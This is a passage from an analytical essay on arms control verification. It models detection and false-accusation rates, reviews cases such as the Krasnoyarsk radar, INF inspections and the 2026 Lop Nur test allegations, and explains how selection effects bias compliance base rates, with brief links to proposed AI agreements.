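(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so the chance of finding at least one breach is about 68 per cent. This would deter a government with a threshold of 0.4 but not one with a threshold of 0.8. Ten visits would be enough to pass 0.4, while passing 0.8 would take 27.

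Those figures depend on how the state cheats and how well the inspectors work. If the state cheats at only one site, 20 visits have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and inspectors would need more than 80 visits to pass the 0.8 threshold. If five sites are in breach but inspectors recognise a breach only half the time, the chance of finding at least one in 20 visits drops from 68 to 41 per cent.

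The calculation also assumes that the list of sites is complete. Inspectors could visit all 100 declared sites and still have no chance of finding one that was left off the list. Dresher warned in 1962 that a state might tamper with the population that inspectors sample. The Washington Institute judged in an analysis of Iran's nuclear programme that rushing to build a bomb at declared facilities was probably not the most likely danger. It added that Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had all used known sites to make material for weapons, so declared sites still need watching.

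Inspections of declared sites can also discourage cheating elsewhere by making it less profitable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) considers how verification affects both the value of evasion and the chance of detection. A government that has to build a secret plant because inspectors watch the declared one will pay more and may produce less. If this reduces *G* from 4 to 2 while *L* stays at 6, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Deterrence still requires some risk that the hidden plant will be discovered, which could come from intelligence or from a right to inspect suspected sites at short notice.

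### Detection in time to respond

The prospect of being caught after its weapons are ready may not deter a state from cheating, so the relevant *d* is the chance of being caught while other states can still act. The Washington Institute reports that, for Iran, the United States considered a year's warning enough to organise a diplomatic or military response.

Whether monitoring deters cheating can depend on how long a response takes. Suppose a secret project takes three years and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year. The chance that they discover it before it is finished is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, which is above the threshold of 0.4. But if they need a year to respond, only discoveries in the first two years count, and the chance drops to 36 per cent. This is below the threshold, so the project is now worth attempting, even though the monitoring is as good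 as before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development, during which growing computing power leaves less time to respond.

Extra inspections can help deter cheating by shortening the time a violation goes unnoticed. Avenhaus imagines an inspection at the end of each year that finds every violation, and a violator whose gain grows until discovery. Without earlier inspections, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain. Adding a perfect inspection at mid-year limits any violation to six months, so the penalty need only exceed half a year's gain. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the best time for it is after four months, and the penalty must exceed eight months' gain. Making the date of a perfect extra inspection unpredictable lowers the necessary penalty from half to about 37 per cent of a year's gain.

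### What follows detection

Much of the early debate on arms control was about how to detect violations. In *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) asked what would happen after a violation was detected. He argued that a government will not fear detection if it expects to discourage other states from reacting, get around their countermeasures or endure them.

To add his question to the deterrence condition, suppose that other states respond to a detected violation with probability *r*, and that the violator otherwise keeps its gain. Deterrence then requires *d* × *r*, rather than *d* alone, to exceed *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 4, *L* is 6 and the chance of a response is even, *d* must be above 0.8. With the same *G* and *L*, even certain detection does not deter if *r* is below 0.4.

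Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, considers four possible consequences of a violation: hostile world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Restoration alone takes away only the benefits of the agreement, so it is a weak threat against a government that never valued them.

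Punishment can come without formal sanctions, though. Blandford argues in a law review article that states have faced hostile alliances, rearmament by rivals and a loss of informal cooperation after breaking security commitments. Chayes is more sceptical about formal sanctions, which tend to leak and are hard to sustain. She adds that the threat of military action may give a government another reason to seek weapons in secret. If so, a harsher threat raises both *G* and *L* and may not deter cheating.

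The case of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk partly supports Iklé. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts that Moscow had already built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border without an American reaction. Some observers thought the lack of reaction encouraged Moscow to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, about 700 kilometres from the border. Washington never seriously considered leaving the treaty over the radar, but it pressed the issue for years and tied progress on new agreements to it. Moscow eventually agreed to remove the radar. Diplomatic pressure was thus enough to reverse a violation that a weak response may have encouraged.

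### Ambiguity, incapacity and reassurance

Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments often weigh the gains and losses of cheating in this way. They argue that governments usually sign treaties that suit their interests, and officials then follow the rules by routine because reconsidering every decision would take too much time and effort. They attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skills, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, so heavier penalties would have done little to improve their reporting.

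The evidence that deliberate violations are rare is weaker. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption. Critics reply that compliance may be high because many agreements require little change. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme was a deliberate violation, not the result of unclear wording or a lack of capacity. Chayes and Chayes's view, which scholars often call the managerial account, is probably strongest for reporting duties and for treaties that require governments to regulate private companies, but it explains much less about secret weapons programmes.

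One treaty can have both deliberate and involuntary violations, and monitoring affects them differently. Suppose that 10 of 100 parties cannot comply and another five cheat whenever *d* is below 0.4. When *d* is 0.2, there are 15 violators and outsiders discover three on average. When *d* is 0.8, the five cheats comply but the other 10 still cannot, and outsiders discover eight on average. Recorded violations nearly triple even though deliberate cheating has stopped. Forecasters should separate violations by cause before estimating the effect of inspections.

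Verification also matters to governments that would rather comply because, as Chayes points out, they need reassurance that others are complying too. The model can include this by letting *G* depend on what a government believes about its rival. If a government suspects its rival is cheating and fears falling behind, its gain from cheating might rise from 4 to 9. With *L* at 6, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Good monitoring of a compliant rival prevents this suspicion, so it can reduce the temptation to cheat as well as raise the chance of discovery.

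Chayes thinks the Cold War arsenals deterred the superpowers far more than verification did. Both sides had so many weapons that a slight imbalance could not have threatened either. In the model, this means *G* was small, so even modest monitoring could have been enough. The few violations she counts under those treaties are therefore weak evidence about an agreement in which a small secret advantage could be decisive.

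## What satellites can see and what inspectors can see

Modest monitoring was enough for the early Cold War treaties partly because negotiators limited only what a satellite could count. SALT I barred new launchers for land-based long-range missiles, and those launchers were concrete silos that took months to dig. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites (one from 1974) with up to 100 interceptors at each. SALT I set no limit on missiles or warheads, because satellites could not see spare missiles in a warehouse or count the warheads under a nose cone.

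### Counting from orbit

Both 1972 agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. But neither side had to change its existing construction and assembly practices, so missiles could still be built indoors. In effect, the rule kept missile fields and radar sites visible to satellites, but not production.

Negotiators wrote counting rules for weapons that satellites could not tell apart. SALT II limited each side to 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit.

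SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. The Soviet Union used its allowance on the SS-24 and described another missile, the SS-25, as a modernised version of the old SS-13. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 an illegal second new type. A modernised missile had to stay within 5 per cent of the original's size, launch weight and payload, so the charge depended on American estimates of two Soviet payloads that the United States had never weighed. Moscow never conceded the point. By 1985 Washington counted nine cases of Soviet violations across several agreements, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department official's review of 35 years of US compliance reports. A dataset that takes all such findings at face value gives the SS-25 the same weight as the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow admitted was a violation.

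### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because from there they can warn of an attack but cannot track missiles over the interior or guide interceptors towards them. In the early 1980s, American satellites found a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) gives the fullest account of what followed.

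| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | The United States raises the radar in the treaty's joint commission |
| 1984 | The State Department's compliance report includes the finding |
| 1987 | Three members of Congress visit the site |
| 1988 | The United States presses the issue at the treaty's review conference |
| September 1989 | Gorbachev agrees, in a letter to President Bush, to dismantle the radar |
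| 1990 | The US report records Foreign Minister Shevardnadze's admission of "a clear violation" |
| 1991 | The US report records that dismantling has begun |

For six years Moscow maintained that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also offered a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have covered Krasnoyarsk. The visitors from Congress doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking satellites, and Soviet negotiators later had to concede this in the commission. The visitors also largely agreed that the radar could not direct a missile defence. Moscow had apparently chosen the site for convenience, and the radar would have added almost nothing to Soviet defences.

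The case was well suited to remote monitoring. A radar of that size takes years to build and cannot be moved, and its location was itself the violation, so one good photograph was nearly enough to prove the charge. The visit helped politically, but the Americans had made their finding three years earlier.

The Krasnoyarsk case also shows that whether an alleged violation enters the record can depend on who makes the accusation. Washington made its charge public shortly after announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty, and the charge helped to answer critics of that programme. Moscow complained about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union made no progress with it. A count of violations based on American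 reports or on admissions will include Krasnoyarsk but omit Thule and Fylingdales.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, which both sides could move by truck and keep in sheds. Neither side could count the other's missiles by satellite alone. The treaty therefore required each side to declare the number and location of its missiles and launchers. Inspectors from the other side made baseline visits to check these declarations and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five, a total of 185 visits for each side over 13 years.

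Each side also stationed monitors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed, but its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Without monitors at the gate, the Soviets could have kept making SS-20s there and passed them off as SS-25s.

The same resemblance caused trouble for inspectors, because SS-25 units took over some former SS-20 bases and both missiles travelled in closed canisters. Inspectors solved this with a neutron detector. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the canister wall. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutron counts around the front of the canister differed. Inspectors compared their readings with reference measurements from a known missile. They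 could tell which missile was inside without opening the canister or learning much about the warhead's design. The measurement made it harder to pass off an SS-20 as an SS-25 and protected the Soviet Union from false suspicion over legal missiles.

Inspectors could not see everything either. They could go only to sites on the agreed lists, and Podvig and Woolf add that the procedures suited the missiles of the 1980s and gave no way to check the characteristics of a new one. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, promised the Senate "high confidence, not perfect confidence". By Ford's account, the missile that the United States later called a violation first flew in 2008, seven years after inspections had ended. The US reports for 2010 to 2013 still listed no INF issue.

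| Task | Satellites and remote sensors | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Find a large radar or a new silo | Very good | Seldom necessary |
| Count mobile missiles | Only those in the open | Good at declared sites |
| Tell similar missiles apart | Poor | Good, with the right instrument |
| Measure a large underground explosion | Rough | Good, with instruments near the blast |
| Find a secret site | Uncertain | Poor without a right to search |

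Even when both sides know the facts, a violation may go unrecorded. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads, which START I did not permit for an existing type, and declared it a new type, the RS-24, though the two missiles were essentially identical. Washington chose not to object, and the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's canister with a red-painted box so that inspectors could tell it from the Topol-M. Podvig and Woolf think that by all indications both governments knew this could count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one. An empty list of START violations therefore partly reflects good relations at the time.

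### The 150-kiloton dispute

Numerical limits cause a different problem, because an inaccurate measurement can make a compliant party appear to exceed them. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the superpowers agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded at distant stations. In a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon recalls that the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The administration judged several Soviet tests to be "likely" violations.

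One of the estimates' two weaknesses was bias. American scientists had learned to convert magnitude into explosive force mainly from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, stood on older, colder rock that transmits waves better, so the same bomb produced a larger reading there. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in force, an uncorrected bias of just 0.1 magnitude units makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 204.

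The other weakness was random error. Suppose the bias is removed and an estimate falls within a factor of two of the true yield 95 per cent of the time. A test of 120 kilotons would then appear to break the limit about one time in four. After ten such tests, all legal, the chance of at least one apparent violation would be about 95 per cent. So a false-accusation rate (*f*) that looks tolerable for a single measurement can become very high for a party that tests often and close to the limit.

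In 1988 each government measured one explosion at the other's test site, using a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing shows the force of the blast. Seismologists could then compare their distant readings with a Soviet explosion whose size both sides had measured. The same year the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The accusations were probably wrong, though the evidence cannot exclude an occasional test slightly above the limit. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two sides had added a right to measure larger tests on site.

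### Very small nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, which removes the need to measure explosions against a limit but makes detection harder. The treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network is already operating, with 307 of 337 planned facilities working, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs it. The facilities detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

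On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. His speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), also accused China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and of using "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the seismic signal. He repeated an earlier American finding that Russia had conducted very small tests. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of the alleged Chinese test. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away, and he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything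 but an explosion.

China denied the US charge of nuclear testing. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of fabricating excuses to resume its own tests, Zhou (2026) reported in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov denied the charge on behalf of both Russia and China, according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*.

The CTBTO (2026), which operates the network, first stated that it had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test. After Yeaw's remarks, it confirmed that its stations had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible because the signals were real but too weak to classify. The estimated locations are about 60 kilometres apart, which could mean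 that there were two separate sources or that the estimates are inaccurate because the signals were so faint.

Independent checks have not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that the site is large, that an underground test might leave nothing to photograph, and that US intelligence has sources the public does not. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, finds the seismic evidence inconclusive but considers China's explanations unconvincing and urges Berlin to take the possibility of a test seriously. SWP's reading seems right, because the monitoring network's failure to identify a test is almost no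 evidence against one so far below its detection threshold, and the public evidence for a test is one government's interpretation of a faint signal.

More sensitive analysis would raise the detection probability (*d*), but it would also raise the risk of false accusations. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's data on the region from 21 to 23 June by searching for signals that resembled those of past events. The routine bulletin lists one event in those three days, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's method produced 30 candidates, which no analyst has reviewed. Twenty of them fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. At that rate, the region would produce about 3,650 candidates a year. If analysts mistook one in a thousand for a nuclear test, China would face three or four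 false accusations a year.

Decoupling lowers *d* further. Kitov notes that even long, tunnel-like cavities weaken the signal by a factor of roughly five to ten, so an explosion of 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes might look no bigger than one of 500 tonnes. However, radioactive material can seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

There is also disagreement about what counts as a test. Rodgers and Bermudez observe that the treaty has no agreed definition of one. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), maintains that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. Even if they do, a seismic station probably cannot distinguish an experiment just below that threshold from one just above it.

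Inspectors might find out by looking for fresh digging or radioactive gas at the site. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, explained in Коммерсантъ's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that such inspections can take place only once the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing one in Namibia. The United States has meanwhile looked for other ways to reduce the uncertainty. In September it set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (2026) reported that it has also been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

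### What this means for *d* and *f*

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most systematic review of the whole record. Baker found that the strongest monitoring systems, including the INF and START inspections and the test-ban network, had no known major failures, while some weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. These findings can't account for violations that nobody discovered. Baker also found no clear violations of the test bans, and the accusations of 2026 have not changed that, but for very small tests this partly reflects the limits of the sensors.

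For inspected agreements, *d* is probably high at declared sites and *f* is low, because inspectors can settle an ambiguity by going to look. Elsewhere, *d* is limited by what intelligence can detect. Uninspected agreements usually have a low *d*, since no rule stops a party from hiding things from satellites, and their *f* depends heavily on how readily governments accuse one another.

Under remotely monitored agreements, *d* depends on the violation. It is close to one for a giant radar and close to zero for a muffled explosion of 100 tonnes. Suppose parties commit ten large, visible violations and ten small, hidden ones, and outsiders discover 90 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small. The record will contain nine large violations and one small one, and a forecaster may conclude that states rarely cheat in small ways. *f* also varies. It is low when an object's existence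 breaks the rule and high when compliance depends on a number that outsiders must estimate.

Using a correction from another class therefore gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, with an observed rate of 8 per cent and an *f* of 0.05, the true rate was 4 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on *d*. A *d* of 0.5 gives about 7 per cent.

A separate base rate is possible, though it rests on very few cases. SALT I, SALT II, the ABM Treaty and the 150-kiloton limit before 1990 add up to roughly 116 party-years. The one admitted violation, Krasnoyarsk, gives a rate of 0.9 per cent per party-year. Adding the disputed charges over the SS-25, the Soviet tests and the American radars raises the count to four, or 3.4 per cent, and the United States made other charges that are not counted here. That range is a fair starting point for an agreement that limits large, fixed objects, but it is of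 very little use for one whose violations would fit inside an ordinary building.

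## Why some agreements get inspection and others do not

Governments decide how to check compliance with an agreement while they are negotiating it. Their choice depends on what they want to limit, how much they distrust each other and what they want to hide. These factors also affect whether anybody cheats, so part of any difference in violation rates between inspected and uninspected agreements is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which agreements get inspectors rather than from what the inspectors do. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than other patients because doctors send the sickest people there.

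### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). By March 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven and the Soviets refused to go above three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

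According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three inspection visits would amount to spying. A misunderstanding at two meetings held without an interpreter made things worse. Soviet officials apparently believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had asked for only two to four visits, while Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten.

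If 20 visits covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 of them a year. Suppose five of these were secret Soviet tests, and inspectors chose tremors at random and recognised every test they visited. Three visits would have had a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 31 per cent chance. The real chances were probably higher, since inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors. But this arithmetic doesn't show that seven visits were adequate and three were not. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

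The gap narrowed further. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six visits or even five. In April 1963 the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described a Western offer believed to be 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three. On 5 August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but still allowed underground tests, the only kind that had needed inspectors. According to the IAEA, Britain and the United States had proposed such a ban a year earlier as an alternative that needed no inspections.

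The 1963 treaty has no inspections, but it covers explosions that other states had a good chance of detecting from outside. A good compliance record under this treaty is therefore poor evidence of how states would have behaved under a complete ban without inspectors. The negotiators never agreed on such a ban, so there is no record of compliance with one.

### Enough to reassure, too much to be safe

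Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, base a general theory on this kind of fear. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. A deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal.

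The first requirement resembles the deterrence condition, with the reward for compliance added. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, *k* its cost, and *T* the gain from succeeding compared with being caught and punished. *S* is the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ is the weight they put on the next period. Using *d* for the detection probability, a deal without inspections is possible only if

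δ[λ + *d*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*T* − *k*.

The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose. The other state withdraws its rewards if the arming succeeds, because new weapons soon become known, or if it fails but monitoring detects the attempt. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 1 and *T* = 6, *d* must be at least 0.31. If the state can arm twice as fast, so that λ = 0.2, *d* must be at least 0.97.

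Inspectors might achieve the necessary *d* when satellites and spies cannot. But suppose any inspections intrusive enough to raise *d* above 0.5 would expose too many military secrets. The slower state could still accept a deal with *d* between about 0.31 and 0.5, but no level of inspection would work for the faster one. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than without a deal and both would save money.

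In the model, states make deals without inspections when outside intelligence is good enough. When it is not, they make deals with inspections if the inspections are safe, and otherwise make no deal. Cases without a deal do not appear in any compliance record.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They reached no deal on aircraft or armies. A limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military production, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Its concern, like Khrushchev's thirty years later,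 was to hide weakness rather than violations.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after 1991 as an example of a deal that failed because inspections were too dangerous for Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown his enemies how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mistook Iraq's obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons. The article's appendix shows that a state in the model stays closed to inspectors even when everyone already knows whether it is arming. Treating a refusal as an admission of guilt will therefore raise the false-accusation rate (*f*).

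They also conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if these had not endangered the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. This is probably too confident, since the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have continued even if inspectors had found no banned weapons.

In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories on those terms. The second round succeeded after both sides settled on narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a severe conflict between transparency and security becoming a mild one. The documents support their interpretation, but it is hard to measure how severe the conflict was except through what officials said,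 and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons may also cite security.

### Which technologies can be inspected

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, attribute part of the variation to two properties of the technology itself. These are distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they will learn more than they should when the technology is widely used in both sectors. Daley applies these two variables to AI.

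Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapon technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970; agreements with various means of checking | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft; many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology; some agreements, several with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology; one agreement, the BWC |

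Their main result concerns the bottom right cell, which they call a dead zone. States have repeatedly tried to limit the technologies in this cell and have almost always failed. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

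The two accounts differ on why SALT I succeeded after talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the rockets. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept military missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. In both accounts, the agreement covered weapons that had become easy to check.

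Five cases are too few for a firm rule, and scholars who know how negotiations ended may be more inclined to code a technology as difficult. Still, the BWC is clearly unusual because it is a formal ban in an area where states have otherwise failed to agree. A forecaster who uses it to represent all uninspected agreements is relying on one of the hardest cases to check.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because civilian and military systems will look alike and AI will be widely used. Daley is more hopeful about large clusters of AI chips, which are easier to see. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies, so checking what it does could reveal their secrets. Daley expects a feedback loop in which fear of spying restricts access, restricted access leaves doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts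 to demand more access.

### Two routes to an agreement

The relationship between the parties also affects the kind of agreement they make. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes a state less sure of its rival's intentions.

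The effect of new doubts depends on what the state believed before. States that expected cooperation may have relied on an informal understanding. New doubts lead them to hedge, as Vaynman puts it, by writing the understanding down and exchanging some information. States that expected cheating had no agreement. New doubts make them think cooperation might work, but they take the risk only with intensive verification. Her example is the INF Treaty, which followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, when American officials disagreed about whether he really wanted limits.

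The book grew out of a dissertation of the same name, in which Vaynman (2014) tested the argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other causes, both leadership change and unrest made an agreement more likely, and their effect on the type of monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship. She tested which agreements states sign, not whether they keep them. But if she is right, inspected agreements will tend to have less trustworthy members.

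Suppose upheaval raises the estimated chance that a friendly state wants to cheat from 10 to 30 per cent, and lowers it for a hostile state from 90 to 70 per cent. Friendly states sign lightly monitored deals and hostile states sign inspected ones. If these estimates are right and inspectors deter half of the would-be cheats, 35 per cent of the hostile states will cheat. If light monitoring deters nobody, 30 per cent of the friendly states will. The inspected deals then have the higher violation rate, even though inspection halved it.

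### Easy promises and willing members

A high compliance rate may also mean that an agreement requires very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), partly in reply to the managerial account of Chayes and Chayes. They measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A country that plans to build 90 missiles will comply with a limit of 100 whether or not anybody checks. A limit of 50 is deeper and gives the country more to gain from cheating. In the deterrence condition, raising the gain *G* from 1 to 6 while the loss *L* stays at 6 raises the necessary detection probability from 0.14 to 0.5. States that cannot arrange enough enforcement will tend to choose shallow agreements, which they then keep.

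Defenders of the managerial account can reply that depth is very hard to measure, because nobody knows what a state would have done without the treaty. A shallow promise can also become deep, as when the country that planned 90 missiles wants 150 ten years later and the limit starts to bind. So good compliance does not prove an agreement shallow, but the compliance rate still does not measure what treaties achieve. For forecasting, the objection of Downs and his co-authors seems right, because a record of kept promises is useful only if the new promise would be about equally tempting to break.

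In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein raised a related problem about which countries join treaties. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which countries commit not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons had found that countries which accepted this commitment restricted payments less often. Von Stein argued that the commitment mostly screened for countries already prepared to comply and did little to constrain them. Much of the apparent effect disappeared when she accounted for this selection.

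Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both select which countries join and change how they behave. They questioned the assumptions behind von Stein's statistical method, compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found a substantial difference in behaviour. Their reply makes it harder to dismiss the treaty's effect, but both sides accept that the countries that join differ from those that do not. In arms control, for example, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. A violation rate among NPT members therefore leaves out some of the states that most wanted the bomb.

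### How the bias changes a base rate

Uninspected agreements include promises that few states want to break, promises that outsiders can check without inspections, and promises that are too hard to check. Suppose that eight of ten uninspected agreements are easy to keep, with a true violation rate (*v*) of 1 per cent, and the other two are tempting to break and hard to check, with a rate of 30 per cent. The average is 6.8 per cent. As an estimate for a new agreement, that is nearly seven times the true rate if the agreement is easy to keep, and less than a quarter of the true rate if it is tempting to break and hard to check.

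Selection can also distort the apparent effect of inspections in either direction. Suppose that inspections always halve cheating, from 20 to 10 per cent for tempting promises and from 2 to 1 per cent for easy ones. The result then depends on where the inspectors go:

| | Inspectors mostly check tempting promises | Inspectors mostly check easy promises |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting promises among inspected agreements | 80% | 10% |
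| Tempting promises among uninspected agreements | 10% | 80% |
| True violation rate, inspected | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| True violation rate, uninspected | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| Apparent effect of inspections | Cheating more than doubles | Cheating falls by 88% |

Correcting for undetected violations does not solve this problem. If outsiders detect 80 per cent of violations under inspection and 20 per cent without it, and make no false accusations, the observed rates in the middle column are 6.6 per cent with inspection and 0.8 per cent without. The correction recovers the true rates of 8.2 and 3.8 per cent, but inspections still seem to increase cheating.

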